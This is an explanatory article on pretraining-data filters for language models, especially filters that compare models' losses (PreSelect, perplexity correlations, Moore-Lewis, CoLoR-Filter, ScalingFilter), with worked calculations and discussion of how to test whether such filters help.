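# Can Pretraining-Data Filters Based on Comparing Models Be Trusted?

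## What pretraining-data filters do and what trusting one requires

A pretraining-data filter chooses which documents a language model learns from in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. During pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Most of this text comes from the web, where readable prose is mixed with menus, spam, keyword lists and many copies of the same page, so developers discard most of what they collect before training starts.

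A newer family of filters compares models to decide which documents to discard in the last stage of filtering. A developer measures how well several existing language models predict a sample of documents, then keeps the documents that show a chosen pattern. The pattern may be that stronger models consistently predict the document better than weaker ones, or that two particular models differ on it in the desired direction. Judging such a filter requires some knowledge of how web text is processed before the filter runs, and of the older filters it competes with.

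### From web crawl to data pool

Many open training sets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2007. Each new crawl holds 200 to 400 tebibytes of text, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a guide to the dataset of that name. The pages are in HTML, so developers first extract the readable text and drop headers, menus and advertisements. Common Crawl also supplies extracted text, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that it contained too much menu text and that models trained on their own extraction scored higher.

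Some rules compute a simple property of a document and compare it with a threshold. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), lists typical ones: a document should have between 50 and 100,000 words, a mean word length of 3 to 10 characters, and no more than 30 per cent duplicated lines. Other rules check the page's address against a blocklist or its language against a list of wanted languages.

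Rules can remove the wrong text. One common rule requires a high share of alphabetic characters, which removes garbled pages but also mathematics pages full of formulas. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied the usual thresholds to 39.1 billion documents and kept 32.6 per cent of them. It kept 87.3 per cent after dropping five rules, loosening three and exempting pages on mathematics, science and code from all the rules. Later filters cannot recover the pages that rules remove.

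Then developers remove duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. The standard tool for near-copies is MinHash, which reduces each document to a short set of numbers computed from its word sequences. Similar documents share many of these numbers. Penedo and colleagues set MinHash to catch pairs at least 75 per cent alike. They also found that removing more duplicates is not always better. When they removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, starting from the newest, only a tenth of a 2013 crawl survived, and it was worse than the text they had removed. No later crawl had picked up the surviving text again, and much of it was advertisements and keyword lists.

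*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of documents left after each step. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents. Rules cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates cut them to 9.7 billion. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) counts tokens instead, and starts from a different copy of Common Crawl. Keeping only English left 28.2 per cent of the original tokens, the full set of rules left 13 per cent, and the finished training set contained 2.1 per cent.

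The last filter selects from the data pool, which is the text that remains after rule-based filtering and duplicate removal. The share it keeps, called the retention rate, is often about a tenth. Developers can also repeat high-scoring text as well as discard low-scoring text. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the developers discard the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of a topic's text and repeat the top 5 per cent seven times.

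### Loss, perplexity and benchmarks

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text is low when it gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. A token given probability p has a loss of −log₂ p bits, so the loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and four bits for 1/16. Suppose two models predict "Rome is in Italy", which has 16 characters (counting spaces) and four tokens.

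| Token | Model A: probability | Model A: bits | Model B: probability | Model B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| is | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| in | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Italy | 1/2 | 1 | 1/16 | 4 |
| Total | | 8 | | 12 |

Dividing the total by the length of the text gives bits per character: 8/16 = 0.5 for model A and 12/16 = 0.75 for model B. Model A predicts the sentence better, and three of the four bits between the two models come from the word "Italy", where it helps to have learned some geography. For a text of N tokens and T characters the general formula is

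BPC = (1/T) · Σᵢ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), with i running from 1 to N.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Model A has an average loss of 2 bits per token, so its perplexity is 2² = 4; model B has an average loss of 3 bits, so its perplexity is 2³ = 8. A perplexity of 4 is what a model would get if it chose among four equally likely tokens at every step.

Perplexity can mislead when models split text into tokens differently. Suppose model B split "Italy" into two tokens and the sentence's total stayed at 12 bits. Model B would then average 2.4 bits over five tokens, and its perplexity would drop from 8 to about 5.3 although it predicted the sentence no better. Its bits per character would stay at 0.75. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses bits per character to compare models from different makers. It also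 gives every model the same 1,900 tokens of context, because more preceding text makes prediction easier. Some researchers divide by bytes instead of characters, which serves the same purpose.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. Loss can be computed without an answer key because any text supplies its own next tokens, while a benchmark score gives some evidence of an ability people care about. Most model-comparison filters use losses on documents and use benchmark results to decide which models count as better.

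### Rules, chosen examples and model comparisons

Some datasets are filtered only with rules, including FineWeb, the 15-trillion-token set that Penedo and colleagues built. To find good thresholds, they measured more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl and looked for ranges where the worse text was over-represented. That gave 16 candidate rules, and they kept the three that most improved benchmark scores in trial runs. One of them removes documents in which 12 per cent of lines or fewer end in punctuation. Together the three removed about 22 per cent of tokens, a small share compared with a filter that keeps only a tenth. Rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they check only surface features of a text. A well-punctuated page with no real content passes, and *FLUX* (2026), which describes another web-text pipeline, concludes that removing such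 pages usually takes a trained model.

To build a classifier filter, developers choose examples of good text, train a small model to tell them from ordinary web text, and keep the documents that most resemble the examples. The best-known case is *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024). It trained a fastText classifier, a very fast model that works from the words and word pairs in a document, on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages that had passed rule-based filtering. The other half were positive examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The filter then kept the top-scoring 10 per cent of the pool.

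DCLM's positive examples are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text rather than encyclopedia articles or books, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out. The DCLM team also tried Wikipedia and book-like collections, but chose the instruction mix because the resulting models scored higher. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), developers typically work this way, trying candidate examples, checking benchmark results and trying again, so the benchmarks shape the filter even when nobody names them as its target.

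FineWeb-Edu, a stricter subset of FineWeb, replaces the chosen examples with a written description of good text. Penedo and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large chat model, to score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Their prompt focused on school-level knowledge so that the model would not simply favour technical papers. They trained a small regression model on 410,000 of these scores and used the other 50,000 to check it. They then ran it over all of FineWeb and kept pages with a rounded score of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. They chose 3 because it gave the best balance between benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and other benchmarks such as HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose plausible continuations.

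Model-comparison filters judge a document by the losses that models have on it. PreSelect, introduced in *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025), favours documents on which the losses of six models rank those models in the same order as their benchmark results do. An earlier method, perplexity correlations, applies a similar idea to whole websites. Measuring several models' losses on trillions of tokens would take too much compute, so PreSelect scores a sample and trains a fastText classifier to extend the scores to the rest. The resulting filter is much like DCLM's, except that a calculation on model losses, rather than people, chose its positive examples. An ordinary perplexity filter, which keeps whatever one model predicts well, belongs to neither type because it doesn't compare models.

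Papers use the word "heuristic" differently. Xu and colleagues and *FLUX* use it for hand-written rules, while Shum and colleagues use "human heuristics" for both rules and the human judgements behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. PreSelect's data pool had already been through the standard rules and duplicate removal, so Shum and colleagues' statement that PreSelect bypasses strong human heuristics doesn't mean it does without rules. It does without hand-picked positive examples, though people still chose the models and the 12 benchmarks that rank them. The terms "rule-based filter" and "classifier filter" are less ambiguous.

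"Quality" needs the same care. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), it means a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, which the paper treats as a stand-in for benchmark performance. A high score from any of these filters means that a document matches some criterion, but only training a model can show whether it learns more from that document.

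### Four claims to test separately

"This filter works" can mean four things. A filter can pass one of the tests below and fail another, and no single experiment covers them all.

The most basic claim about a filter is that it improves the targeted capability. To test this, researchers train two otherwise identical models, one on the filter's selection and the other, the random baseline, on the same number of tokens drawn at random from the same pool. If the baseline were raw Common Crawl instead, the comparison would also include the effect of the rules. DCLM standardises such comparisons with a common source of text, a fixed training recipe for each model size and 53 evaluation tasks. Scores also vary by chance, so Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of their data, with different random samples and starting weights, and averaged the scores. Small models score near chance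 on mathematics and code, so *Olmo 3* measures the loss on correct answers instead. This gives a usable signal early, but a model can assign a correct answer more probability and still be unable to produce it.

The gain may not extend to held-out benchmarks, meaning tests that played no part in building the filter, because scores can rise without much change in ability. Huang and colleagues cite a case in which extra multiple-choice training data raised multiple-choice scores by over 10 points but left scores on TriviaQA, a test of open questions, unchanged. Checking for this requires scoring the same pair of models on tests that influenced no decision, including the choice of retention rate. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, one version of the filter selects text using 39 benchmarks and is evaluated on 10 others. The *Olmo 3* team set aside four benchmarks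 until release. Each matches an ability the team was already targeting, so they are better at exposing overfitting to particular tests than at showing a loss of breadth.

Developers tune filters on small models because large ones cost too much, so they also have to show that the gain holds for larger models and longer training. They can test this by repeating the comparison at several sizes. DCLM provides five scales, from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion training tokens up to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens. Its pools grow along with the models, however, so even a strict filter leaves enough fresh text, whereas the supply of real web text is limited. Under a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need 20 trillion tokens, more than five passes over the 3.8 trillion in the finished DCLM set. To study this shortage, Mohri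 and colleagues fix a sample of the web, vary model size and training length independently, and ask which version of the data reaches the lowest loss, however much compute that takes.

The last claim is that nothing else of importance gets worse. No experiment can fully establish this, because the list of things that might get worse is endless, so researchers have to guess where harm is likely and test there. The makeup of the selected text offers hints. FineWeb-Edu, for example, contains relatively more about education and history than FineWeb and less about business, entertainment and travel. Useful tests include measuring loss separately on different kinds of text, such as dialects or forum posts, and running benchmarks for social bias. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 one-billion-parameter models on two such benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.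 The models differed only in their data recipe, and some used different quality filters. The benchmarks pair a stereotyped sentence with a version that reverses the stereotype, and count how often the model gives the stereotyped one the higher probability.

Such side effects are easy to confuse with noise. Yahia and colleagues trained a smaller model ten times, changing only the random seed, and found that its overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 3.94 percentage points and its score for stereotypes about physical appearance by 19.44. A comparison of one filtered model with one baseline could therefore show a gap that large in a narrow category even if the filter had no effect.

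## Scoring documents by how well they rank a set of models

PreSelect favours documents on which the models' ranking by loss, lowest first, agrees with their benchmark ranking. Shum and colleagues call the degree of agreement a document's predictive strength.

### Predictive strength step by step

The calculation has four steps:

1. Average each model's benchmark results and order the N models from worst to best.
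2. Measure each model's loss on the document in bits per character.
3. Go through every possible pair of models and count the pairs in which the better model has the lower loss.
4. Divide the count by the number of pairs, which is N(N − 1)/2.

If C₁ is the loss of the worst model and C_N the loss of the best, the formula is

S = (number of pairs i < j with Cᵢ > Cⱼ) / (N(N − 1)/2).

Suppose the four models in a panel, ordered from worst to best, have losses of 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.80 on a document.

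| Worse model | Better model | Losses | Does the better model have the lower loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 and 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 and 0.92 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 0.95 and 0.80 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 0.90 and 0.92 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 0.90 and 0.80 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0.92 and 0.80 | Yes |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the document scores 5/6, or 0.83. A score of 1 means the losses reproduce the benchmark order exactly, and a score of 0 means they reverse it. Losses in random order score 0.5 on average. The score S is a rescaled version of Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Tau equals 2S − 1, which is 0.67 here.

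The direction of the score is easy to get wrong. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to study benchmarks but describes the result as the share of misordered pairs, with zero as the ideal. A developer who followed that description would keep the documents that PreSelect discards.

The PreSelect score depends only on the order of the losses. In the example, the gap of 0.02 between models 2 and 3 matters as much as the gap of 0.15 between models 1 and 4. Shum and colleagues chose ranks because the loss on a single document, especially a short one, can jump when the text contains something odd. The alternative was Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If the four models average 40, 50, 60 and 70 on the benchmarks, the Pearson correlation between these averages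 and the losses is −0.85. Now suppose the document contains a strange string that raises model 2's loss from 0.90 to 3.00. The correlation weakens to −0.31, but the PreSelect score is still 5/6, because model 2 is now wrongly ranked below model 1 but correctly ranked below model 3. In general, one erratic model can affect only the pairs it belongs to, which is 5 of the 15 pairs in a panel of six. The drawback is that a document on which the best model is far ahead scores no higher than one on which it is barely ahead.

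Shum and colleagues scored 300 documents from each of the 3,000 most frequent web domains in their data pool. They kept these 900,000 documents, about 0.6 billion tokens in total, separate from the text they later trained on. They estimated from the number of arithmetic operations that running their panel of six models on all the documents would take 25 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Scoring trillions of tokens this way would take thousands of times more compute.

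Losses on a single document are noisy. The 900,000 documents in PreSelect's pool average fewer than 700 tokens, or about 3,500 characters. When Huang and colleagues measured how closely losses on web text track benchmark scores, the correlation kept strengthening until the sample reached about 3 million characters.

### Scoring whole websites with gamma

The perplexity-correlation method reduces this noise by averaging over many pages of a website. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) used 90 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. They ran them on a sample of RedPajama V2, an open collection of web text in five languages, and kept the 9,841 web domains with at least 25 pages in the sample. For each domain they drew 25 pages, cut them into 512-token chunks and averaged the loss in bits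 per byte, first over chunks and then over pages. This gave each domain 90 losses, one per model.

They then calculated a statistic called gamma for each domain:

γ = Σ sign(y_k − y_l) · (r_k − r_l), summed over all pairs of different models k and l.

Here y_k is model k's error on the target benchmark, and r_k is its rank when the 90 losses on the domain are sorted from lowest to highest. The sign is +1 if model k has the higher error and −1 if it has the lower. Gamma is high when the models that make more errors on the benchmark also have higher losses on the domain.

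The four losses from the earlier example can represent one domain. From worst model to best, their places are 4, 2, 3 and 1. The six pairs contribute 2, 1, 3, −1, 1 and 2, which add up to 8. A perfect order would give 10, so this domain reaches 0.8 of the maximum. (The full formula counts each pair twice, which doubles both totals.) PreSelect's score treats all pairs alike, whereas gamma weights each pair by the distance between the two models in the loss ranking, so swapping the top and bottom models lowers gamma much more than swapping two neighbours. Multiplying out the sum shows that gamma is Spearman's rank correlation times a constant, as long as no two losses are equal, although Wu and colleagues call it a variant of Kendall's tau. Spearman's correlation in the example is also 0.8.

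Gamma has a maximum of about 1/3, not 1, on the scale that Thrush and colleagues use in their proofs, where they divide each rank by the number of models and average over pairs. If their reported coefficients are on that scale, a gamma of 0.33 is close to a perfect ranking. With an average of 22 benchmarks as the target, they report values from −0.07 to 0.32 for domains in DCLM's raw pool. In DCLM's pool after rule-based filtering and duplicate removal, the values ran only from 0.23 to 0.33, and most were above 0.29. On that scale, almost every domain in the cleaned pool ranked the models nearly correctly, so gamma could do little to distinguish between domains.

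Thrush and colleagues select data by taking all the text from each domain, starting with the highest gamma, until they reach their target number of tokens. Suppose the top three domains hold 5, 10 and 20 million tokens, and the target is 12 million. The method takes all of the first domain, 7 million tokens of the second and nothing from the third. It never repeats text, because earlier work found that repetition makes models worse. A theorem links gamma to how much each domain's loss matters for the benchmark, under simplifying assumptions. Thrush and colleagues also train a fastText classifier on the chosen domains to select individual pages.

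Averaging scores over a domain smooths out odd pages but gives a site's good and bad pages the same score. Shum and colleagues also object that grouping documents by website adds another human assumption. Scoring each document separately avoids both problems but is noisier.

Averaging within a document also hides differences. Wu and colleagues calculated gamma for single tokens, for chunks of 30 words and for whole documents, using 32 models. With GSM8K as the target, the values varied about half as much across documents as across tokens. Most tokens gave little information about which model was better, and a small fraction gave a lot. In a long document, averaging can hide those few informative tokens among many that all models predict about equally well.

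### The benchmarks that define "better"

Both scores start from a ranking of models, so the choice of benchmarks decides what the filter looks for. PreSelect takes its ranking from Huang and colleagues, who used 12 benchmarks:

- Knowledge and common sense: NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA (factual questions), ARC-Challenge (school science questions), HellaSwag and MMLU.
- Coding: HumanEval, MBPP (short Python tasks) and DS-1000 (data-science code).
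- Mathematics: GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), SAT-Math (questions from the US college entrance exam) and MMLU-Math (the mathematics part of MMLU).

A "better" model is therefore one that answers more factual questions, writes more correct code and solves more mathematics problems. Skill at conversation, translation or handling long documents does not count. Benchmarks on which the models differ more also have more influence on the average. In PreSelect's panel, GSM8K scores rise from 10.7 for the weakest model to 42.5 for the strongest, while HellaSwag scores rise only from 76.2 to 84.2.

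The panel consists of six models from Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The averages below come from the individual results that Huang and colleagues list. They measured the losses in bits per character on three large samples of text.

| Model | Average of 12 benchmarks | Loss on web pages | Loss on Python code | Loss on mathematics papers |
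|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 30.0 | 0.629 | 0.379 | 0.510 |
| Llama-2-7B | 31.9 | 0.612 | 0.354 | 0.500 |
| Llama-1-13B | 33.7 | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.487 |
| Llama-2-13B | 36.4 | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.475 |
| Llama-1-30B | 39.9 | 0.577 | 0.321 | 0.456 |
| Llama-1-65B | 43.8 | 0.557 | 0.308 | 0.441 |

The knowledge benchmarks alone would rank these six models in the same order, as would the coding benchmarks alone. The mathematics benchmarks would too, except for a tie between Llama-2-7B and Llama-1-13B. A developer who wanted a filter for code would therefore get the same score for every document from the three coding benchmarks as from all 12. The order places larger models above smaller ones and, at equal size, newer models above older ones.

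The choice of benchmarks matters more when the models come from several makers. DeepSeek-LLM-7B averages 48.9 on the knowledge benchmarks, against 54.2 for Llama-1-13B, but it leads by 24.3 to 16.0 on the coding benchmarks. It also has lower loss than Llama-1-13B on Python code and higher loss on web pages. With a coding target, documents on which the DeepSeek model has the lower loss would score higher, while a knowledge target would favor documents on which Llama-1-13B has the lower loss. Averaged over all 12 benchmarks, the DeepSeek model leads by less than half a point, so a small change in the list of benchmarks could reverse their order.

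Thrush and colleagues show how much the selected text can depend on the target benchmark. They calculated gamma separately for eight benchmarks, using the same 90 models and losses each time. When the target was ARC Easy, a set of easier school science questions in English, 99 per cent of the selected text was English, compared with 63 per cent of the pool. They also used translations of LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. When the target was the French version, 16.9 per cent of the selected text was French, compared with 10.4 per cent of the pool, and 58 per cent was English.

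### One family of models or many

The two methods use very different panels:

| | PreSelect | Perplexity correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 6, all from Llama 1 and 2 | 90, from many makers |
| Model size | 7 to 65 billion parameters | 33 million to about 9 billion parameters |
| What gets a score | 900,000 documents | 9,841 web domains |
| Target | Average of 12 benchmarks | One benchmark at a time, later an average of 22 |

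Shum and colleagues first tried models from several families and found that the data they selected did no better than random data. They attribute this to the benchmark results, because models that have only been through pretraining are sensitive to prompt wording, and a prompt that suits one family may not suit another. Two models can then swap places in the ranking for reasons unrelated to ability, which changes every document's score. Models from the same family are more likely to respond to a prompt in the same way. A small panel also takes less compute, since every added model has to process all 900,000 documents.

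The argument for variety is that models from one family differ in too few ways. Thrush and colleagues wanted models with different sizes, designs and training data because they were looking for text that good models predict well regardless of their other traits. Public models also come from training runs costing millions of dollars, which no single group could repeat for a data-selection experiment. The researchers' predictions were least accurate for models trained on unusual data, such as Microsoft's Phi series, and they suggest that an even more varied panel might help.

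The models in both panels differ in more than ability. In the Llama panel the main confounder is size. Larger models usually memorise more of their training data, and within each series the larger model always ranks higher, so the score can't separate text that takes more skill to predict from text that a larger model remembers better. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring losses on text newer than the models. But PreSelect scores pages from a pool built on Common Crawl, and the Llama models may have trained on some of those pages.

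The models in a mixed panel use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokenizer that splits French words or code awkwardly can raise a model's loss on that kind of text, even when loss is measured in bits per character, and this may look like a difference in ability. This is a smaller problem for PreSelect because Llama 1 and Llama 2 use the same tokenizer.

Differences in the date of the models' training data can distort scores from either panel. Suppose a page describes an event that is in Llama 2's training data but too recent for Llama 1's. Both Llama 2 models might then predict the page better than all four Llama 1 models, including the two largest. That would reverse the expected order of five of the 15 pairs and lower the page's score from 1 to 0.67, however well written it was. The classifier that Shum and colleagues trained on their scores provides weak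 evidence of such an effect. The words that count most against a document include "COVID-19", "coronavirus", "2020" and "2021", but news pages from those years could also score badly for other reasons, such as repeated boilerplate. A developer could test for the effect by comparing the average scores of pages from different years.

The panel's 90 models also provide much less independent information than 90 unrelated models would, because they come from a few families. Many are versions of one Pythia model with about 6.7 billion parameters, saved at different points in a single training run, so they differ in little besides how long they had trained. When Thrush and colleagues mapped the models by their losses, models from the same family clustered together.

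Shum and colleagues think the mixed panel probably explains why perplexity correlations did little for an already heavily filtered pool. That is plausible, but the two methods also differ in the unit they score, the formula, the size of the models and the target benchmarks. The only direct evidence about the panel comes from the early trials with mixed families, which Shum and colleagues describe only briefly. A clean test would score the same documents with both panels, keep every later step the same and compare the models trained on the two selections.

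### How much a perfect score proves

Six models form 15 pairs, so a document can have only 16 different scores: 0, 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 1. With so few steps, some documents will score well by luck. Suppose the losses on every document put the models in a random order. Six models can be arranged in 720 ways, and only one matches the benchmark ranking, so about one document in 720 would get a perfect score. Among 900,000 documents, about 1,250 would get a perfect score and another 6,250 would have one pair out of order. Scores would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

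Chance affects the score less when the panel has more models. If the order of N models is random, the standard deviation of the score is the square root of N(N − 1)(2N + 5)/72, divided by the number of pairs.

| Models | Pairs | Possible scores | Chance of a perfect score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 in 24 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 15 | 16 | 1 in 720 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 45 | 46 | 1 in 3.6 million | 0.12 |
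| 90 | 4,005 | 4,006 | Practically zero | 0.04 |

The last row assumes that each of the 90 models is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, independently of the others. Models from the same family tend to move together, so the figure for a real panel of 90 would be larger.

Larger models usually predict text better whatever the text is, so real losses are far from random. Average losses on web pages and on mathematics papers both put the six Llama models in exactly the benchmark order, so each sample would score 1. Average losses on Python code reverse one pair, Llama-2-7B and Llama-1-13B, so that sample would score 14/15. Single documents are noisier than these large samples but show the same tendency. Shum and colleagues found about 200,000 documents with a score of exactly 1, which they used as positive examples for their classifier. That is more than a fifth of the documents they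 scored and 160 times the number expected by chance.

Given the 1,250 figure, luck alone can't explain the perfect scores, but a document with a perfect score isn't necessarily special. Much of the agreement arises because the larger models do better on almost any text. Thrush and colleagues found the same with their 90 models when they tested how well losses predicted the benchmark results of models left out of the calculation. A model's plain average loss over all domains explained 86 per cent of the variation on ARC Easy, and a selection of domains based on gamma explained 89 per cent. The selection did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, but the margins were small. A document's score is useful to a developer when compared with the typical score in the same pool, which is likely to be well above 0.5.

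Perfect scores also depend heavily on the exact ranking of the models. Llama-2-7B and Llama-1-13B are less than two points apart on the 12-benchmark average. Huang and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can move a single benchmark result by about two points, although averaging 12 results cancels some of that variation. If the two models changed places, every document that now scores 1 would drop to 14/15, and a different set of documents would score 1. Developers can check for this sensitivity by recalculating the scores with close pairs swapped or left out.

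## Scoring documents by comparing two models

Several methods that need less compute compare only two models. Unlike PreSelect, they use the size of the gap between the models' losses. They differ mainly in which two models they compare.

A single model's loss is hard to interpret on its own. Very low loss often means that a text repeats patterns the model already knows, and very high loss often means noise. *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (Li, Song and Wang, 2026) therefore selects data with mid-range loss to train forecasting models. But a difficult text and a noisy one can have the same high loss, and *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes telling them apart by one model's loss as notoriously challenging. A second model helps because random characters are about equally hard for both models,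 so the difference between their losses is close to zero.

### An in-domain model and a general model

Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, wanted to pick, from a large general collection, the sentences most useful for modelling one kind of text. They trained one model on that kind of text, which they called in-domain, and another on a random sample of the general collection. The score of a sentence s is

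score(s) = H_I(s) − H_N(s),

where H_I is the loss per word under the in-domain model and H_N the loss per word under the general model. They kept the sentences that scored below a threshold. A sentence with losses of 7 and 9 bits per word scores −2, so it looks in-domain. A garbled sentence with a loss of 14 under both models scores 0. So does a stock phrase with a loss of 4 under both, although a filter that used only the in-domain loss would rank it first.

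The justification comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose part of the general collection is in fact in-domain text. The probability that a sentence belongs to that part is

P(in-domain | s) = P(s | in-domain) · P(in-domain) / P(s).

The factor P(in-domain) is the same for every sentence, so only the ratio P(s | in-domain) / P(s) affects the ranking. The negative logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two models' total losses. Moore and Lewis divided this difference by sentence length because the undivided difference mostly measured length, with a correlation of −0.92 in a sample of 1,000 sentences. Selecting by the undivided difference favoured very short sentences and worked no better than random selection.

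Moore and Lewis tested the score with speeches from the European Parliament as the in-domain text and 3.4 billion tokens of news as the general collection. A simple model trained on all the news had a perplexity of 135 on held-out speeches. Training on the 36 per cent of the news with the lowest in-domain loss reduced this to 124. Selecting by the difference score reduced it to 101, using less than 7 per cent of the news. They did not show that the better fit improved any practical task, but later work on machine translation did. Axelrod (2015), in *Data Selection with Fewer Words*, reports that training on only the most relevant 1 to 20 per cent of the data gives smaller, faster and often better translation systems.

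The score can rank sentences only if the two collections differ. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) aims to improve on the method. Its abstract, reprinted in Ohio State University's *Clippers 10/13*, states that if both collections come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero and the method produces no ranking.

### A model before and after fine-tuning

Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, apply the same subtraction to neural language models. They train a small "prior" model on ordinary web text, then fine-tune a copy of it, which means training the copy further on a small set of target data. The score is the copy's loss minus the prior model's loss, and the filter keeps the documents with the lowest scores. The derivation has four steps:

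1. The aim is to choose a set of documents S, of fixed size, so that a model trained on S gives the target data D the highest possible probability, P(D | S).
2. By Bayes' rule, P(D | S) = P(S | D) · P(D) / P(S). Since P(D) does not depend on the choice of S, it is enough to maximise log P(S | D) − log P(S).
3. Each of these two probabilities is an average over all possible models, which nobody can compute. The method replaces each average with a single model: the fine-tuned copy for P(S | D) and the prior model for P(S).
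4. If the documents are independent of one another, the total is a sum with one term per document, and each term is the difference between the two losses.

The last two steps have a drawback. Each document is scored independently, so two near-copies of a good page both score well, and the formula does not reward variety. Brandfonbrener and colleagues rely on duplicates having been removed earlier to limit the problem. They also tried updating both models as the selection grew, which should favour new material, but training became unstable and the result was worse than random selection.

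A 2024 study used two models of 150 million parameters to select text from C4, an older set of cleaned Common Crawl text. One target was 25 million tokens of books, and the other was 7.4 million tokens of training questions, with correct answers, from eight multiple-choice benchmarks. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text matched one trained on 25 billion random tokens, using 25 times less data when the target was books and 11 times less when it was the benchmarks. When the filter kept one document in 16, the whole process, including scoring, took about a fifth of the compute of random training for books and a little over a third for the benchmarks.

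Subtracting one model's loss from the other's accounts for much of the gain. Among 150-million-parameter models each trained on 3.1 billion tokens, random text gave an average score of 46.3 on the eight benchmarks. Selecting text by the fine-tuned copy's loss alone gave 46.0, and selecting by the difference between the two losses gave 49.1. Scores fell on two of the benchmarks, but those two were so noisy that even training on eight times as much random text did not raise them.

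CoLoR-Filter has the same weakness as the Moore–Lewis score when the target is not distinct. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried it with C4 itself as the target, comparing an earlier and a later checkpoint of one model, and found no gain over random selection.

Later work supports the idea that this kind of selection improves what it targets, with less sign of a wider benefit. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) built a much simpler related filter, which keeps the documents that bring the pool's word frequencies closest to those of the target benchmarks. They trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens each, keeping between 20 and 100 per cent of the DCLM dataset. Accuracy on the seven targeted benchmarks rose with each step towards stricter selection, while average accuracy on four others fluctuated around the unfiltered result.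 Because the filter counts words and uses no neural model, the result is a warning about targeted selection in general but does not directly test CoLoR-Filter.

### A small model and a large model

*ScalingFilter* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares two models that share a design and training data but differ in size. A document's "quality factor" is the small model's perplexity on it divided by the large model's, and the filter keeps the documents with the highest ratios. With losses in bits per token, the ratio equals 2 raised to the power of the loss gap (the small model's loss minus the large model's), so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by the gap. The default pair is the 124-million-parameter and 774-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

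The argument starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. The best-known one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. For two models trained on the same data, E and the data term cancel, which leaves a gap of A(1/N₁^α − 1/N₂^α) between the small model, of size N₁, and the large one, of size N₂.

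Li and colleagues then use a finding from the DeepSeek LLM paper, which compared scaling laws across datasets. The best model size for a compute budget grows as a power of that budget, and the exponent, a = β/(α + β), was higher for better data. If A and α + β stay fixed, a higher a means a lower α and therefore a larger gap. With commonly cited constants (A = 406.4, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), a is 0.45 and the predicted gap between the two GPT-2 models is 0.33, measured with natural logarithms. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.32, a is 0.52 and the gap is 0.64.

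The conclusion depends on A being the same for good and bad text. If A were half as large for the better text, the gap in the example would fall back to 0.32 and the advantage would disappear. The filter also applies a scaling law to one page at a time, although the law describes average loss on the kind of text the models trained on, and a single page may look nothing like that text.

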